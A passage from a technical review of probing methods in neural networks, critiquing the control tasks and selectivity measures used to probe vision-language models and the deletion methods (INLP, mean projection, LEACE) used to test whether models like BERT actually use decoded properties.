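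This would explain why all the encoder probes, across seven models, scored between 47.0 and 50.5. Only InstructBLIP's projector, which receives the question as well as the image, scored clearly above 50, at 57.0. The low encoder scores are therefore weak evidence of a fault in CLIP.

### The shuffled-label control

As a control, Chandhok and colleagues shuffled the labels and retrained the probes on LLaVA-NEXT. They cite Hewitt and Liang for this method, and take low accuracy on the shuffled labels as evidence that the probes are valid.

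| Task | Chance | Vision encoder | Projector | Decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (Pascal VOC) | 6.7 | 10.4 | 10.6 | 15.5 |
| Dog breeds | 6.7 | 4.7 | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| Spatial relations | 25 | 25.4 | 23.6 | 22.5 |
| Counting | 25 | 23.8 | 25.7 | 9.0 |

Most of these figures are near chance. The higher ones for everyday objects may reflect uneven class sizes, which would let a probe beat the chance rate of 6.7 per cent by always predicting the most common label. The control helps to rule out luck and leaks between the training and test images. But like any label shuffling scored on held-out examples, it can't show that these probes were too weak to learn the task themselves.

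The score of 9.0 per cent for counting at the decoder is odd. If the four counts are equally common and the test labels are random, even a probe that always gives the same answer should score about 25 per cent. With 2,160 test scenes, the standard error of a score of 25 per cent is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75 / 2160}$, or 0.9 points, so 9.0 is about 17 standard errors below that.

The figure may be a misprint. It could also arise if the team shuffled the training labels but scored the probe against the real ones. Because the vectors separate the counts well, a probe trained on shuffled labels would assign each count whichever label happened to be slightly more common among its training examples. Its score against the real labels could then be far below or far above 25 per cent, depending on the shuffle.

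The odd figure also distorts selectivity. Selectivity for counting is 70.6 points at the encoder (94.4 minus 23.8) and 72.2 at the decoder (81.2 minus 9.0). The decoder therefore scores slightly higher, although its probe was 13.2 points less accurate on the real labels. Subtracting chance accuracy instead gives 69.4 points for the encoder and 56.2 for the decoder.

For dog breeds, selectivity falls from 85.7 points at the encoder to 32.6 at the decoder. The control scores at the two stages are almost identical, so the fall in selectivity almost entirely reflects the drop in accuracy on the real labels. The decoder may have discarded the breed information, or it may have kept it in a form or at a position where a linear probe on averaged vectors couldn't detect it. The control task can't distinguish between these explanations, because shuffling the labels produces the same result in both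 cases.

### Lost in the decoder, or harder to read?

The experiments by Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation. They trained linear probes on the last layer of LLaVA-1.5's decoder, again using averaged vectors, and compared them with linear classifiers trained on CLIP. The last column of the table gives the model's own best accuracy without further training, obtained by calculating the probability it assigned to each class name.

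| Images | Classes | CLIP, linear classifier | Decoder, linear probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 47.6 |
| Flowers | 102 | 98.6 | 96.2 | 26.8 |
| Cars | 196 | 91.5 | 82.8 | 48.8 |
| Everyday objects (Caltech101) | 101 | 97.6 | 97.3 | 85.6 |

Some information, especially about cars, became harder to extract, but most was still available at the end of the decoder. *Response Wide Shut* cites this study only for its finding that the decoder does worse than CLIP, and leaves out its conclusion that the decoder largely preserves the information.

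The two sets of results seem to conflict. In the same LLaVA-1.5 model, a decoder probe scored 96.2 on 102 flower species in one study and 34.1 on 15 bird species in the other. A shortage of training images can't explain the gap, since the flower probe had about 20 images per species, while the dog-breed probe had about 100 per breed and scored 25.9.

A more likely cause is the choice of tokens. Zhang and colleagues averaged over the tokens of the image and the question, before the model had answered. Chandhok and colleagues describe averaging over the decoder's "output response tokens", which suggests the tokens of the answer itself. A probe on those tokens may mostly recover the word the model chose. This would explain why LLaVA-NEXT's decoder probe and its text answers have identical accuracy on Pascal VOC, counting and spatial relations. The explanation doesn't fit every model, since InstructBLIP's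 decoder probe scored 60.7 on birds while its answers scored 13.0.

Zhang and colleagues also retrained LLaVA-1.5's projector on ImageNet while leaving the decoder unchanged. The accuracy of the model's text answers then reached 85.7 per cent, so this decoder can pass on detailed visual information that arrives in a suitable form. Before retraining, the model was right on 82.7 per cent of images from classes that its training data mentioned more than 10,000 times, and on 3.0 per cent from classes with fewer than ten mentions. Chandhok and colleagues take a similar view of the training data, so the two groups disagree more about whether the decoder loses information than about the remedy.

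More recent studies avoid averaging. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes at each layer of Qwen3-VL 8B on artificial diagrams of five nodes joined by arrows, and compared the probes' accuracy at individual positions. Accuracy was almost the same at the start of the decoder as at the end of the encoder. It changed little from layer to layer at the image positions. Among the text positions, it rose sharply at the words that named the node or arrow in question.

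When asked about the direction of an arrow, the model was right 53.9 per cent of the time, barely above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Yoshida and colleagues report that probes could still decode the direction. However, they required only that a probe's accuracy exceed chance, which is a low standard because some of the hundreds of positions will meet it by luck. A shuffled-label control would help if researchers searched for its best position in the same way. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) guards against a similar problem by using one part of the data to choose the layer and another to measure the probe's accuracy there.

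Probing single positions also created a new shortcut. In pilot runs, some probes predicted the colour of node A almost perfectly by outputting whatever colour was in the patch, without identifying the node. The shortcut disappeared after Yoshida and colleagues added training diagrams without node A, for which the correct answer was that the node was absent.

*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traced individual mistakes through the decoder. The images showed familiar things with an unfamiliar number of parts, so the correct count conflicted with the one a model would have learned from language training. MLP probes at the last prompt token predicted a count from 1 to 9 at every layer. The paper then examined images for which a Qwen model had given the familiar but wrong count.

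A probe at some intermediate layer gave the true count a probability above one half in 49.8 per cent of these cases for the 3-billion-parameter model and 62.5 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model. The analysis used only layers where the probe was right on more than 90 per cent of held-out images, though searching several layers makes a match easier to find. In later layers, the familiar count replaced the true count. So for roughly half or more of these mistakes, the correct count was available partway through the decoder, and the error arose after the model had processed the image.

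## Which controls do probes of vision-language models need?

Probes of vision-language models need a separate control for each shortcut that could predict their labels, such as the image's texture, the kind of object it shows or the wording of the question. Five studies from 2026 used random labels, altered images or altered prompts as controls. In the four that used random labels, probe accuracy fell to about chance. That result does not rule out memorisation, because the probes would have scored about the same however much they had memorised. Blank images and altered prompts were more informative because they showed how well a probe could do with only part of the input.

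### What takes the place of the word type?

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks rely on words that recur in new sentences, and images have no obvious equivalent of a word type. Two photographs almost never share an identical patch, and the vector for a patch depends on the rest of the picture. Researchers therefore have to choose a looser unit, such as an object's category, a scene that appears in several pictures, or an image paired with several questions.

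Suppose a probe is trained to predict whether a photograph shows one, two, three or four animals. Sheep tend to appear in groups and cats alone, so the probe could predict the number from the kind of animal without counting. In an invented example, there are 40 kinds of animal, each appears in its usual number in 70 per cent of its photographs, and the four numbers are equally common overall. A probe that recognises the animal and always gives its usual number is right 70 per cent of the time.

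A matching control task gives each kind of animal one fixed random number. Every photograph of sheep might be labelled "two" and every photograph of cats "three", however many animals it shows. Researchers then train a second probe on these labels and test it on new photographs of the same kinds of animal. The table compares this control with two others, assuming that both probes recognise every animal.

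| Labels | Accuracy of a probe that only recognises the animal | Accuracy of a probe that also counts |
|---|---|---|
| Real numbers | 70 | 95 |
| One random number per photograph | 25 | 25 |
| One random number per kind of animal | 100 | 100 |
| Real numbers, shuffled within each kind of animal | 70 | 70 |

The probe that can't count has a selectivity of 45 points when the control gives each photograph its own random number, which looks like strong evidence of counting. Its selectivity drops to −30 when the control gives each kind of animal one random number, which indicates that the probe could have got its whole score from the category.

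Shuffling the true numbers within each kind of animal is a version of the within-position control that Mehrafarin and Konstas used for chains of thought. It gives a selectivity of 0 for the probe that can't count and 25 for the probe that can, so it measures how much of the score the kind of animal can't explain.

The control that assigns one random number to each kind of animal is harder to interpret, because even the probe that counts has a selectivity of −5. Almost any probe can memorise its 40 labels, whereas a control task for tagging has tens of thousands. Control accuracy therefore mostly measures how easily the probe recognises the kind of animal, and low selectivity is not evidence that the vectors lack the count.

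Researchers can also remove the shortcut from the data. They can collect photographs in which every kind of animal appears equally often at each count, or test the probe on kinds of animal that were not in its training data.

Control tasks can use scenes or single images in the same way. A researcher could give each image one random answer, train the probe on some questions about each image and test it on others. None of the five studies discussed here gave each category, scene or image a random label and then tested the probe on new examples from it.

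### Random labels

*CARD* (Majumdar, Kögel and Bulling, 2026) probes models for what an agent in a simple grid world believes, knows and should do next. Two agents hold levers that open gates for a third, the traveller, and each agent can see only nearby cells. The researchers showed the models four to eight frames of a scenario with either a statement that matched it, such as that the agent saw the traveller crossing, or the negation of that statement. They then trained linear probes to distinguish matching statements from their negations.

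In *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied cases where a model chose correctly between "left" and "right" but switched to a wrong third option, such as "behind", when it was added. They trained linear probes to predict the true relation from the vector at the prompt's last token. They used prompts the model had answered correctly for training, and prompts where it had chosen the wrong added option for testing.

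In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) tested whether models register that an image is missing. They gave nine models the same 1,000 questions with the right photographs and with black images, and trained a probe at every layer to tell the two conditions apart.

All three teams retrained some of their probes on random labels. The table gives the range of accuracies across models.

| Study | What the probe predicts | Real labels | Random labels | Guessing |
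|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majumdar and colleagues | Whether a statement matches the scenario | 91.6–100 | 47.4–52.0 | 50 |
| Ma and colleagues | Spatial relation | 98.5–100 | 18.1–27.3 | 25 |
| Hong and Quan | Whether the image is black | 99 or more | 47.8–48.6 | 50 |

Randomising the labels breaks spurious correlations as thoroughly as genuine ones, so a probe that exploits a spurious correlation should score poorly on random labels. Majumdar and colleagues argue instead that such a probe should also score highly on them. If every false statement contained the word "not" and no true one did, a probe could score 100 per cent on the real labels by detecting that word, and it would still fall to 50 per cent on random labels. Their result therefore shows only that the real labels are related to the vectors in some way.

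The reported selectivity of at least 43 points may also be too high for the probes in the main results. The control covers three of the four models, and its real-label accuracies are higher than those in the main results. For belief in Qwen2-VL, real-label accuracy is 98.1 per cent in the control and 81.5 per cent in the main results, presumably because the two cover different sets of probes. Subtracting the control-task accuracies from the main results for belief would give selectivities of about 30 to 44 points.

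Ma and colleagues make the strongest claim about memorisation, concluding that neither probe capacity nor memorised labels can explain their original probes' score of 99.8 per cent. When they retrained the probes on random labels, the probes fitted 99.1 per cent of the training labels on average, but gave the true relation for only 24.5 per cent of the test prompts.

The high training score shows that the probes had ample capacity to memorise, as expected when each probe had only 800 training examples to fit and the vectors contained between 896 and 4,096 numbers. The low test score does not measure memorisation, as is the case with any shuffled labels.

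Memorised images still can't explain the 99.8 per cent, because Ma and colleagues kept all the pictures of each rendered scene together in either the training set or the test set, so no test image appeared in training. Their conclusion is therefore correct for individual images, although it rests on this split rather than on the random labels.

Neither the split nor the random labels show whether the probe learned the task itself. Every picture shows a sphere with either a cube or a dog, so the probe may have learned where the sphere appears in the frame rather than found a general representation of "left of". Testing it on new pairs of objects would help distinguish these explanations.

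Ma and colleagues' results also show why researchers should draw random labels more than once. For one model, InternVL2.5-1B, the test scores from five sets of random labels had a standard deviation of 11.4 percentage points. With 1,139 independent test prompts, sampling error would produce only about 1.3 points.

Some of the extra variation may arise because several prompts share a scene. Another likely reason is that the team scored the probes against the true relations, which can push a score far above or below 25 per cent. The same may have happened in Chandhok and colleagues' counting control.

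### Selectivity at two points in one model

*Cosine Misleads* also used random labels to compare two points in the same model. It trained models to produce "latent" vectors that resemble the relevant part of an image, and to feed them back as input before answering. The questions came from V*Bench, a test of finding details in cluttered photographs. Selectivity was above 25 points where the model produces its answer, but below 10 at the latent vector.

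The comparison is useful because both probes have the same design and the same answers to predict, although the random letters can't measure the probe's capacity. Accuracy at the latent vector was 32.5 to 41.9 per cent. Always answering A would score 37 per cent, so the latent vectors were of little or no use to the probe.

The reported selectivity is less reliable than these accuracies. In the version of the model trained with added noise, the latent probe scored 41.9 per cent. Its expected accuracy on the random letters was 25 per cent, so its selectivity should have been about 17 points. The reported figure was below 10, so the control probe must have scored at least 31.9 per cent, more than two standard errors above its expected accuracy for 191 questions. The study describes only one random assignment of letters, so chance may have made this probe look less selective than it was.

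### A probe that memorised its questions

One of Hong and Quan's results probably shows memorisation that their random labels could not have revealed. At the first layer of Llama 3.2 11B, the probe was 19 per cent accurate at telling photographs from black images. Chance for two equally common answers is 50 per cent, although Hong and Quan describe the 19 per cent result as chance.

The model's design suggests an explanation. Llama 3.2 passes image information to its language layers through cross-attention, so before the first cross-attention layer, the vector at the last text token depends only on the question. Each question therefore produces two identical vectors there, one labelled "photograph" and one labelled "black". If one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a probe that memorises the question will predict the wrong label.

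Hong and Quan used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into fifths and tests on each fifth after training on the other four. If they assigned the vectors to folds at random, the twin of a test vector was in the training set about 80 per cent of the time. A probe that had memorised its training set perfectly would get all of those test vectors wrong. In the other 20 per cent of cases, both twins were in the test set and the probe would get one of the two right, so it would score about 10 per cent overall. The observed score of 19 per cent is close to this.

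The random-label control used only the photographs, so each question appeared once and memorising it could not affect the result. The control covered three other models, but not Llama. This kind of memorisation lowers a probe's score, so it can't explain the scores of 99 per cent or more in later layers. Putting both versions of a question in the same fold would still have given a cleaner result.

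### Blank images

A blank-image control tests whether a probe can predict the label from text alone. Ma and colleagues replaced each picture with a white one of the same size, ran the models again and trained new probes on the resulting vectors. New probes are needed because a probe trained on vectors from real images could fail on vectors from blank ones just because they differ from its training data.

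The new probes predicted the true relation 13.7 per cent of the time on average, compared with 99.8 per cent for the original probes, so the wording of the question and the list of options can't explain the original score. This is much better evidence than the random labels provide, because the new probes were trained on the real labels and could have used any textual cue that predicted them.

The score is surprisingly far below 25 per cent. On average, the probes gave the wrong added option a probability 34.5 percentage points higher than that of the true relation. How Ma and colleagues selected their prompts may explain this. If a model tends to choose "behind" whenever it is available, then "behind" will usually be the right answer when the model answers such a prompt correctly. A probe trained on these correctly answered prompts learns to associate the option with the answer, but in the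 test prompts the added option is always wrong.

So the text did contain a cue, but it pointed to the wrong answer. With a different selection of prompts, a similar cue could have raised the probe's score. Researchers therefore can't assume a text-only probe would score at chance, even when the labels are balanced.

A blank image removes everything visual, so it can't show which part of the picture a probe relies on. Ma and colleagues removed some visual shortcuts by building a dataset that shows each scene once with each of the four relations. Recognising the scene or the objects therefore doesn't reveal the relation.

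Simple cues, such as a patch of colour on one side of the frame, could still reveal it. Researchers could check for these by training a linear classifier on the raw pixels of shrunken images. If this classifier also scored close to 99.8 per cent, the probe's accuracy would be weak evidence of what the model had learned.

### Noise images

Black images differ from photographs in obvious ways, such as brightness, so Hong and Quan also tested images of random noise. Their probes again distinguished these from photographs with at least 99 per cent accuracy. They argue that simple differences between pixels can't explain the result, because noise has "natural low-level statistics".

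Random noise and photographs have very different low-level statistics. Hong and Quan drew pixel values from a normal distribution with a mean of 128 and a standard deviation of 50, on a scale from 0 to 255. If each pixel is an independent draw, neighbouring pixels differ by about 56 on average. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. A classifier could therefore separate the two kinds of image by measuring how much neighbouring pixels differ, without recognising any content.

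Noise images help rule out overall darkness as the explanation, but they don't rule out texture. Cutting photographs into squares and rearranging them would break up the objects while preserving the colours and most of the fine texture.

An unrelated photograph would be an even closer match, since it has natural texture and recognisable objects but doesn't contain the answer to the question. Hong and Quan tested the models' answers with unrelated photographs, but they don't report a probe for that condition.

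They also argue that their random-label control rules out the possibility that a probe can separate any two sets of inputs. But that control divided a single set of photographs at random, so there was no systematic difference between the two groups. A better test would be to train a probe to separate photographs from slightly darker copies. If that probe also scored 99 per cent, the same score for separating photographs from black images would be much less impressive.

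Hong and Quan conclude from their probes only that the models' vectors register the absence of an image. They don't claim that the vectors contain the information needed to answer the question. Their caution is justified, though the probes may be detecting an unusual texture or brightness rather than absence itself.

### Altered prompts

Some properties depend on the question as well as the image. In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) trained linear probes to tell whether a question concerned a particular object. They used artificial images of coloured shapes and trained the probes on the vectors of the patches showing each object. They put the question before the image so that it could influence these vectors.

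In one task, the model had to count the shapes of a certain colour. In another, it had to say whether a certain shape was present, and in a third, it had to say which shape was in a certain position, such as above the green square. In each task, accuracy was about 50 per cent in the early layers of Qwen2.5-VL 7B and highest in the middle to late layers.

For the controls, Song and colleagues kept the pictures and the labels but replaced the question with an empty prompt, a caption naming all the objects in the picture, or a caption naming three objects that weren't there. They trained separate probes for each control, and all of these probes stayed at about 50 per cent in every layer.

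This rules out more explanations than random labels do. If the questions had mostly concerned red shapes or shapes on the left, the control probes could have learned that pattern, because they had the same pictures and labels. Their failure shows that category shortcuts and low-level image statistics don't predict the labels well enough for a linear probe to use them.

Song and colleagues also conclude that the effect comes from the task and not from mentioning an object. Their controls support this less well, because the captions name either every object in the picture or none. A question about red shapes mentions only one colour, and the word "red" may change the vectors of red objects whether or not there is a task. A caption such as "The picture contains a red shape" would test this.

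This objection applies less to the spatial task, because a question about the shape above the green square names neither the shape in question nor the other shape the probe must distinguish from it.

Altered text can also reveal shortcuts in the wording of a prompt. In *CARD*, some of the matching statements had an extra clause saying that the agent couldn't see the event, and came with pictures limited to the agent's view. Majumdar and colleagues removed both differences by using the original captions and the full view throughout. The best probes didn't depend on either difference, since their accuracy changed by no more than two points.

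That result still doesn't show that the probes compared the statements with the images. A probe might predict whether a statement is true from its wording alone, unless affirmative and negative wordings are true equally often. Repeating the experiment with blank images would show how accurate such predictions can be.

*Cosine Misleads* probed the average of the question's token vectors as a baseline for the influence of the question's text. These probes chose the right answer 43.9 to 62.2 per cent of the time, 2.7 to 14.7 percentage points less often than the probes at the point where the model answers. But if the image came first, as usual, the model had already received it when it processed the question, so the question's vectors may also contain visual information. Repeating the test with a blank image would separate the influence of the text from that of the image.

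### Which control for which explanation?

The table lists what each control rules out and what it leaves open. "Probe capacity" here means the possibility that the probe learned the task from its labels.

| Control | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random label for each example | Luck and leaks between training and test data | Probe capacity, category shortcuts, language priors, low-level image statistics |
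| One random label per category | Nothing by itself, but it measures how well the probe can memorise categories | Language priors, low-level image statistics |
| Real labels shuffled within each category | Category shortcuts, if the real score is clearly higher | Probe capacity, language priors, low-level image statistics |
| Separate scenes for training and testing | Memorised scenes and images | Probe capacity, category shortcuts, language priors, low-level image statistics |
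| Blank image with a retrained probe | Language priors | Probe capacity, category shortcuts, low-level image statistics |
| Noise image in place of a black one | Overall darkness | Probe capacity, texture |
| Same images and labels, different prompt | Category shortcuts, low-level image statistics | Probe capacity, cues in the wording of the original prompt |

The right combination of controls depends on where the label comes from. If the label is the number of sheep in a photograph, researchers could use blank images to test whether the text alone predicts it, shuffle the real numbers within each category, and train a classifier on the pixels to test for simple visual cues. If the label depends on the question, they could keep the image and change the prompt. Probe capacity is the hardest explanation to rule out with images, because images rarely contain units that are as numerous as words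 and recur as reliably.

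## Does high selectivity show that the model uses the property?

High selectivity is evidence that a probe can predict a property from the representation, but not that the model uses the property to produce its output. Selectivity compares the accuracies of two probes, neither of which depends on the model's output. If an engineer replaced all the layers after the probed one with layers that ignored the property, selectivity would stay the same.

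A probe can find information that the model does not fully use. In LLaVA-1.5, for example, a probe identified flower species far more accurately than the model did in its own answers. To find out what a model uses, researchers have to change either its training or its internal vectors.

### Properties that the training task doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on data in which a property never varied, then checked whether probes could still recover it. The networks had to decide whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. For tense, the researchers used 69,652 of the 392,702 training pairs in MultiNLI, a collection of such sentence pairs, keeping only those in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because the tense was always the same, it couldn't help the networks do the task. They made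 similar sets in which every subject or every object was singular.

A control dataset differs from a control task in that it changes the network's own training data rather than the labels used to train the probe. It tests whether a property can end up in the representation when the network's task doesn't require it.

For comparison, the team trained the same networks on equally large samples of MultiNLI in which the property varied. The table gives the accuracy of MLP probes on the networks trained on varied data, then on those trained on constant data. Random guessing would be 50% accurate.

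| Sentence vector | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 82.4 / 82.2 | 76.6 / 75.7 | 75.5 / 74.4 |
| LSTM, average over words | 82.9 / 82.8 | 79.5 / 78.8 | 76.1 / 75.5 |
| LSTM, maximum over words | 81.1 / 81.0 | 78.6 / 79.5 | 74.8 / 72.4 |
| LSTM, last state | 80.4 / 78.4 | 81.5 / 78.9 | 72.7 / 72.8 |

Probes recovered the property about equally well from both kinds of network. Selectivity would not have distinguished them either, because the probe's training and test data shared no target words, so a word-type control would have scored about 50 for both. For tense, the first network in the table would have had a selectivity of about 32 points with or without variation in its training data.

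Much of the information came from the networks' initial GloVe vectors. On the full MultiNLI, a probe for tense scored 83.7 per cent on the sum of word vectors when the networks started from GloVe and 60.1 per cent when they started from random vectors. Ravichander and colleagues also repeated the comparison with random starting vectors. The tense probe scored 61.3 per cent after the networks were trained on varied data and 61.4 per cent after they were trained on constant data, so even the smaller amount of information that remained did not depend on whether the task required it.

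The control datasets were not perfectly constant. The automatic method for labelling tense agreed with Conneau and colleagues' labels on only 89.4 per cent of sentences, so some present-tense sentences probably remained. An artificial task avoids this problem. The team trained an LSTM to detect whether two strings of the letters "a" and "b" began with the same letter, and inserted a "c", which was irrelevant to the answer, at a random place in half of the strings. The network solved the task perfectly, and a classifier trained on its vectors detected the "c" with 90.3 per cent accuracy. A network can evidently preserve irrelevant information when nothing in its training removes it.

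### Deleting the property from a trained model

Control datasets require training new networks, so they can't show what an existing model uses. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) proposed deleting a property from the model's representation and measuring how the model's output changes. If the model gets worse at its task, it may have been using the property.

Suppose that a linear probe relies on a direction $w$, scaled to length 1. To delete that direction from a representation $h$, researchers compute

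$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

The probe now gives every vector the same score. A new probe might still find the property in other directions, so Elazar and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it used from the vectors, and repeated this on what was left until a new probe scored no more than one point above the share of the most common label.

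They tested this on the last layer of BERT, a model trained to predict hidden words from the words on both sides. In the experiment below, BERT could see the word it had to predict, and its accuracy was about 94 per cent before any deletion. The last two columns show its accuracy after deleting the property and after deleting the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions deleted | Words right, property deleted | Words right, random deletion |
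|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The random deletions show how much damage comes from losing that many directions, regardless of which ones. As another check, Elazar and colleagues added the correct labels back as extra numbers and retrained the output layer. Accuracy returned to at least 92.7 per cent for every property except dependency relations, where it reached only 73.8, so INLP had removed other information along with the dependency relations. They call this check a "selectivity" control, but it is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's measure.

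Phrase boundaries in BERT's last layer are the clearest case of a decodable property that the model didn't use. Probes predicted them about 25 points better than guessing, yet deleting them did not hurt BERT's predictions. But when the target word was hidden, deleting phrase boundaries around the middle of the network reduced accuracy, so BERT may use them earlier.

Elazar and colleagues also conclude that probe accuracy doesn't correlate with a property's importance, because the rank correlation between accuracy and the drop in word prediction was close to zero over the six properties. This is weak evidence, because the raw accuracies aren't comparable when the share of the most common label ranges from 11 to 86 per cent. Subtracting that share from each accuracy raises the rank correlation to 0.77. But this figure isn't reliable either, because the more directions INLP deleted for a property,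 the more word prediction dropped, without exception. Elazar and colleagues warn against ranking properties by importance when the deletions differ in size.

The effect of a deletion also varies between words. When the target word was hidden and information about coarse parts of speech was deleted, accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82.3 to 16.6 per cent, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 42.9 to 34.3 per cent. In some sentences BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final".

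Hewitt and Liang's control task is a poor baseline for such tests. A probe for random word labels works by recognising words, so deleting the directions it uses makes words harder to recognise, which should hurt BERT's ability to predict them. When Elazar and colleagues tried this baseline, deleting those directions did less damage than deleting the linguistic property and more than deleting random directions, as one would expect whether or not BERT used the property.

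### Deleting too much

BERT's vectors have only 768 numbers, so deleting hundreds of directions leaves little of them. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment, and INLP had to delete 765 directions to remove detailed parts of speech. BERT then predicted 14.6 per cent of words correctly, compared with only 4.9 per cent after deleting 765 random directions. By this comparison, the experiment gives no evidence that BERT uses detailed parts of speech.

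The random deletions were probably too harsh a standard. INLP's directions overlap, so deleting one may remove part of another. In a version of the experiment with hidden words, 738 INLP deletions reduced the number of independent directions in the vectors by only 425. Random directions are almost never redundant, so deleting 765 of them leaves just three dimensions. Researchers should compare INLP with random deletions that remove the same number of independent directions, rather than with the same number of deletions.

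Mean projection avoids most of the damage. For each label, it takes the average vector of the words with that label, subtracts the average vector of all other words, and deletes the resulting direction, so 45 tags require only 45 deletions. Another method, LEACE, provably removes all the information about the labels that a linear probe could use.

| Deletion of detailed parts of speech | New probe's accuracy | Words right | Words right, random deletion |
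|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 10.8 | 14.6 | 4.9 |
| Mean projection | 16.7 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| LEACE | 16.3 | 71.0 | 94.0 |

The results for mean projection and LEACE are much better evidence of use. New probes did little better than the 13.2 per cent accuracy of always guessing the most common tag, and deleting as many random directions had almost no effect on BERT. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report only one run on one model, but the differences are large. Still, any deletion also removes whatever correlates linearly with the tags, so BERT may depend on something closely related to parts of speech instead.

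### Why deleting the probe's own direction isn't enough

Many studies skip the repeated deletions and remove only the direction their probe found. *Refit the Probe* shows that this usually leaves the property in place. Its evidence comes from small networks trained on three tasks in which the answer changes with each new symbol.

- **Parity.** The network reports whether the number of ones so far is odd. For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the answers are yes, yes, no, yes.
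- **Permutations.** The network tracks which of six possible orders three objects are in after a series of swaps and rotations.
- **Brackets.** The network reports how many brackets are currently open, up to ten.

The study compared five kinds of four-layer network, training each kind four times on each task. At the best layers, probes for the correct answer scored between 93.8 and 100 per cent. The shuffled-label controls stayed at their baselines, so selectivity was close to its maximum on every task.

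Deleting the probe's direction cost the networks no more than 4.9 per cent of their accuracy above chance on parity and permutations, but nearly a third on brackets. Researchers would normally conclude that the networks used the property on brackets and not on the other two tasks. (An appendix gives drops of 19 and 32 per cent for two of the parity networks, so the sizes are uncertain.)

But *Refit the Probe* then trained new probes on the altered vectors. In 58 of the 60 networks, the new probe's accuracy was within two points of the original's. The altered vectors still contained the information, so the network's accuracy couldn't show whether the network needed it.

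To illustrate the problem, suppose a vector has two numbers that both equal the answer $y$, so $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads only the first. Deleting the probe's direction gives $(0, y)$, from which a new probe can still read the answer perfectly. If the rest of the network reads the first number, its accuracy collapses even though the answer is still available. If it reads the second, the deletion has no effect on accuracy, even though the network depends completely on the answer.

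The deletion fails not only because it removes just one direction, but also because it removes the wrong one. In this example, the line between the two answers' average vectors is the diagonal, and deleting it removes both copies at once. More generally, if all classes have the same average vector, no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess. This is why mean projection can succeed with one direction per label when the probe's own directions fail.

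The study instead used INLP with up to 100 deletions, on vectors of 128 numbers. On parity and permutations, nine of the ten combinations of task and network type lost between 78 and 98 per cent of their accuracy above chance. Deleting the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 3.9 per cent. The study concludes that the networks did depend on these representations.

On those two tasks, the conclusion is less informative than it seems, because the probed property was the answer the network had to give and most of the deletions were in the last layer, directly before the output. If no linear probe can recover the answer there, the network's output layer can hardly recover it either. The bracket task gives stronger evidence, because the deletion in the Transformer was in the first of its four layers. Deleting 32 directions removed 83 per cent of its accuracy above chance, whereas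 deleting random directions removed 4 per cent.

INLP also often reached its limit on deletions before it had removed the property. After the deletions, new probes on the parity LSTMs still scored 85.9 per cent on average, although the networks had lost 96.5 per cent of their accuracy above chance. By the study's own argument, this shows that the networks depended on the deleted directions, but not that they needed the property.

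In one parity network, a new linear probe did no better than chance after 23 deletions, but the network's accuracy did not fall. The answer may have remained in a non-linear form, so unchanged accuracy doesn't prove that a network doesn't use a property.

The layer where a probe is most accurate may not be the layer where deleting the probe's direction harms the model's accuracy most. In Mamba-130M, a pretrained language model retrained on the bracket task, the probe was most accurate in the last of 24 layers, at 99.0 per cent. Deleting its direction there reduced the model's accuracy above chance by 0.7 per cent, compared with 46.3 per cent four layers earlier. These were single deletions, so they show where the model is fragile rather than where it needs the information.

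### What counts as evidence of use

A drop in performance is good evidence of use if new probes can no longer find the property and an equally large random deletion does much less harm. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) combines similar requirements in one score. Completeness, $C$, measures how thoroughly an intervention changes the target property, and selectivity, $S$, here measures how well it preserves other properties. Both run from 0 to 1, and their harmonic mean is the intervention's reliability:

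$$R = \frac{2CS}{C+S}$$

An intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity but a completeness of 0, so its reliability is 0. One with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.2 has a reliability of 0.33. More powerful interventions can remove non-linear information too, but *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that they may do more damage to other information.

Steering tests a different claim, that researchers can push the model's output in a chosen direction by changing its vectors. Success shows that the change affects the output, but not that the model normally relies on the property. Steering also doesn't require researchers to be able to decode the property, since Nadaf's function vectors sometimes worked where neither of two readout methods could find the answer.

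Steering can also fail when a property is decodable. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) studied errors by medical language models and found no correlation (−0.002) between the probe's confidence about a case and the effect of steering on it. But deleting the decoded signal lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, and 88 per cent of the signal overlapped with what the models needed for the task. A failed attempt to steer along one fixed direction is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use the information.
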